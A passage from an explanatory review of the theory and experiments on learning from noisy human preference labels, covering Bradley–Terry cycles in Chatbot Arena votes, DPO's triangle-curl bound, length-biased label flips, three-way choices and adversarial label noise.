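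Halving attention thus quadruples the minimum number of labels. On close pairs, an attention of 0.2 and a uniform flip rate of 0.4 both require 25 times as many labels. Unlike a uniform flip rate, however, attention may be lowest on the pairs where a mistake does the most harm, and if it is zero, no number of labels is enough.

This also affects which pairs to label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label is most informative when the vote is close to even, so a developer might collect more labels on such pairs. But if β is 0.1 and the true margins have a variance of 1, a label carries only about 0.002 bits about the margin, even though it is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss. Xing extends the lower bound to algorithms that choose their questions as they go, and the bound still depends on attention.

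Helping annotators notice more may therefore be more useful than adding annotators. Liu and colleagues' reward models improved when annotators could use search engines and other tools, which fits this explanation. A careful review could also distinguish the two kinds of even split. If reviewers with enough time favour one answer 88 per cent of the time, the original voters probably missed something, but if the reviewers also divide evenly, the answers are probably close.

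### Looking for cycles in Chatbot Arena

Xing tested the cycle condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The dataset has 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31 per cent of the comparisons, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models, with 43 independent cycles.

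Cycles accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds. Random variation in the votes would produce some cycles even if true scores existed, so Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and simulated new votes from it 2,000 times. The simulated share averaged 2.5 per cent and exceeded 3.5 per cent in one simulation in 20. Under the fitted model, the probability of a share of at least 4.2 per cent was 0.008, which is strong evidence that no set of scores for the 32 models explains the votes.

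The misfit is small, however. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote compared with the observed percentages, and only about 0.0013 bits after a rough correction for sampling noise. The first figure is close to the 0.0038 bits predicted by Xing's theory, in which the loss for votes near 50–50 should be one-eighth of the average squared cyclic part of the log-odds. The result was similar when Xing required at least 50 or 200 votes per pair, but it weakened to a probability of 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each model.

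Uneven attention is only one possible cause. Suppose model A's true Bradley–Terry score is 2 points above B's, and B's is 2 points above C's, but a quarter of all votes are reversed at random. A then beats B 69 per cent of the time, and B beats C equally often. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to these two figures imply that A beats C 83 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 74. The same percentages arise without any errors if the 2-point margins apply to half of the prompts and the models are equally good on the rest. Xing acknowledges that combining votes across prompts and people can create cycles, and that the result could have explanations other than the attention model.

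The test also compares whole language models, each with many votes. Most preference datasets have one label for each pair of answers, which is not enough to estimate that pair's log-odds. A developer with such data could not check the cycle condition without further assumptions about which pairs are alike.

### Response times and gaze

Other measurements might help if votes alone are not enough. Xing examined data that Tavares, Perona and Rangel published in 2017, in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons, judging which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters recorded their response times and where they looked. The experimenters also set the angles, so they knew the true difference, which ranged from 0 to 3 steps in either direction.

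People differed greatly in how strongly the true difference affected their choices. A one-step difference changed the log-odds by 0.45 for the least sensitive person and by 2.70 for the most sensitive, equivalent to choosing correctly 61 and 94 per cent of the time. Xing counts this as variation in β, although it could reflect differences in eyesight or effort as much as attention.

A single choice contained 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Average response time was 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time contained 0.035 bits about the size per comparison, which is still little because specifying one of four sizes can take up to 2 bits.

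Gaze was linked to choice somewhat as a default is. At a given true difference, looking at one bar for an extra second went with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step in the true difference. The data do not show whether the longer look or the preference came first, since people may look longer at the item they have already begun to favour.

Xing's experiment does not quite show that response times let a developer separate near-ties from large differences that people fail to detect, because every difference in it was plainly visible. Slow responses there meant that the visible difference was small. An annotator who struggles with a hidden flaw might be as slow as one facing a real tie, and an annotator who never suspects the flaw might answer quickly. A better test would use pairs of answers with planted flaws, some obvious and some hard to notice.

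### What more data and larger models cannot remove

Cycles also limit DPO, because its margins are differences between scores. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this problem with what they call triangle-curl. They take three random answers to the same prompt, add up the log-odds around the triangle, square the sum, and average this square over all such triples. Triangle-curl is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

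Their main bound concerns how far DPO's average loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor, one that can give every pair its own probability:

excess loss ≤ capacity term + (triangle-curl)/24 + sampling term.

A larger network reduces the capacity term and more labels reduce the sampling term, but neither affects triangle-curl, which is a property of the preferences. Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess loss that is proportional to triangle-curl, provided that the scores are bounded and no preference is close to certain. Under those conditions, a larger network or dataset cannot reduce the excess loss to zero.

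In the three-item example, if each answer is equally likely to be A, B or C, two-ninths of random triples contain all three, so the triangle-curl is 4 × 2/9, or about 0.89. The theorems then bound the lowest possible excess loss between about 0.0015 and 0.037, and the actual value is 0.028.

The excess loss also limits how far accuracy can drop, where accuracy is how often the model's preferred answer matches the annotator's choice. In the example, the limit is 27 percentage points and the actual drop is 4.4, all from the reversed pair. A positive triangle-curl does not always lower accuracy. When random flips cause the cycles, as in the example with 69, 69 and 74 per cent, the fitted scores still put every pair in the right order.

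The theory uses the annotators' preferences as the target, so triangle-curl cannot reveal a bias that behaves like a score. For example, a uniform liking for confident answers has a triangle-curl of zero. The capacity term also shrinks very slowly in high dimensions. With 1,000 input dimensions, making the network ten times as wide lowers the bound on that term by about 1 per cent, even for the smoothest scores the theorem covers. Wills and colleagues report no experiments and leave a method for estimating triangle-curl from data to future work.

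### Flips that follow the length of the answers

Annotators may default to preferring shorter or longer answers because length is easy to notice. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho and colleagues tested the effect of such a bias using Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. In one test they reversed labels at random, and in another they chose which labels to reverse by answer length, which made shorter answers look better. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with DPO, Dr. DPO and their own method, GAPO, which gives less weight to pairs with unstable margins. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each model ordered correctly.

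| Labels reversed | DPO, random | Dr. DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

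For DPO, reversing 10 per cent of the labels according to length did more damage than reversing 40 per cent at random. Random flips mostly cancel out across similar pairs, but flips that follow length teach the model a simple rule that it can apply everywhere. Dr. DPO fell below 50 per cent, which is worse than chance. The flip rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm the errors will do.

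GAPO was the most accurate method in almost every test, but its lead is hard to attribute to how it handles biased labels. It led DPO by 3.5 points even without added flips. With length-based flips, its lead was 11.6 points at a flip rate of 10 per cent, 4.0 at 20, 2.3 at 30 and zero at 40. DPO was less accurate at 10 per cent than at 20 or 30, which suggests that chance differences between training runs are large.

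### When Bradley–Terry training still finds the right order

Bradley–Terry training still works on some data that violate the model. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study what training learns from recorded pairs of chosen and rejected answers. With unlimited data, training finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the recorded preferences in average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

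The fit is exact if, for each prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer come independently from two separate sources. A developer can arrange this, for example by having a strong model write all the chosen answers and a weak model write all the rejected ones. The score of an answer is then

r(answer) = log(probability under the strong model / probability under the weak model).

This removes cycles, but also the annotator's judgement. If the strong model writes longer answers, longer answers get higher scores. The condition can also fail when someone creates the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, because the two are then closely related.

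When the fit is not exact, a pair keeps its correct order as long as the error in its margin is smaller than the true margin. In the three-item example, the errors are 1.12 for A and B, 1.02 for A and C, and 0.11 for B and C. The true margins are 1, 2 and 1, respectively, so only A and B swap places. Large true margins therefore protect against uneven attention as well as sampling error.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that accuracy also depends on connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons determine the differences that matter on test pairs. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets and tested them on prompts from UltraFeedback. Accuracy was 74.0 per cent after training on HH-RLHF and 78.4 per cent after training on SHP. SHP produced smaller margins, but its connectivity to the test data was almost five times as high. Another reward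 model labelled the test pairs, so these figures do not measure agreement with people.

In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model was correct and 6.6 points when it was not. The fitted scores approached their target in both cases. The violation was designed not to shift that target, but uneven attention generally does shift it.

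These results concern the preferences in the labels. If no annotator notices a flaw, the labels split evenly, and a model that reproduces this split exactly has still learned the wrong margin.

### Asking for the best of three

Another response is to ask annotators something other than which of two items they prefer. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study people whose tastes differ, but whose opinions of different items are related, so that someone who likes a film is also likely to enjoy its sequel. They assume that the values people place on the items follow a joint normal distribution, and prove that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal how these values are correlated.

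Suppose A, B and C are equally popular, so every pair splits 50–50. If tastes for the three are unrelated, each is the favourite of a third of people. But if A and B are so similar that people value them almost equally, C is the favourite of half, and A and B get a quarter each. Asking people to choose the best of three would distinguish these cases, but no number of pairwise comparisons would. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that three-way choices identify all the averages and correlations of people's valuations, up to shifts and changes of scale that don't affect choices.

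They also give an efficient algorithm. For n items and a maximum error of t, the number of answers it needs grows as n²/t², ignoring logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible rate. But the bound on this number also contains the factor 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the smallest probability of any ranking of three items. Three items have six possible rankings, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸, which makes the bound useless as a guide to sample size.

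In simulations with equally popular items and randomly chosen correlations, a model predicted a person's choice between two items from their ranking of four others. It was right 67 per cent of the time when trained on best-of-three answers and 51 per cent when trained on pairs. The gains were smaller on real data. On one set of sushi rankings, the model was right 68 per cent of the time with best-of-three training and 65 per cent with pairs, while a standard model without correlations reached 66 per cent. On jokes and films, best-of-three training beat training on pairs but did about as well as the standard model.

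The method addresses differences in taste but not lapses of attention, because it assumes that people always choose the item they value most. Adding a third answer does not help annotators notice a false claim in the first, and reading three answers may leave them less attention for each.

### Errors chosen by an adversary

In the harshest noise model, an adversary sees all the data and can reverse any share ε of the labels. Zhao's analysis of triplet labels gave an error floor of 2ε in a similar setting. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that this floor applies only to methods that always give the same answer to the same question, and that methods that randomize their answers can halve it.

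In the triplet example, with ε = 0.1, the adversary made the labels split evenly on the 20 per cent of comparisons where two possible rules disagree. If all of those comparisons involve the same pair of answers, a method that commits to one answer could be wrong on all of them, while a method that answers at random is wrong on 10 per cent of all comparisons on average, whichever rule is true.

The lowest error a method can guarantee depends on what the adversary can do. The table gives these lowest errors for ε = 0.1 with unlimited data.

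| What the adversary can do | Fixed answers | Random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse labels of its choice | 20% | 10% |
| Replace whole examples of its choice | 20% | 15% |
| Replace whole examples picked by chance | 11.1% | 5.6% |

Blanc proves that algorithms can reach the floors for random answers. Fixed answers can do nearly as well if no single item makes up a large share of the data. Choosing at random among the original rules is not always enough, so the algorithms first combine several rules by majority vote. The results apply to two-class labels in general, including preference labels if one answer in each pair is definitely correct.

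Hidden flaws can impose the same floor on error without an adversary. Suppose 20 per cent of comparisons depend on a flaw that nobody notices, and no other pairs give a clue about it. The votes split evenly, so 10 per cent of all labels are wrong, and no method can do better than a coin toss on those comparisons. Flipping 10 per cent of all labels uniformly at random imposes no such floor.

Blanc's guarantee also covers errors that depend on attention, length or anything else, since an adversary could imitate any pattern of errors. It requires that at most a share ε of the labels is wrong and that the correct rule is in the chosen family. When the errors are reversed labels, the number of labels needed to come within t of the floor grows as d/t⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures the flexibility of the family. With d = 1,000 and t = 0.05, that is about 160 million labels, ignoring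 constants. The algorithm must also repeatedly find the rule that makes the fewest errors on a set of labels, which ordinary neural network training does not guarantee.
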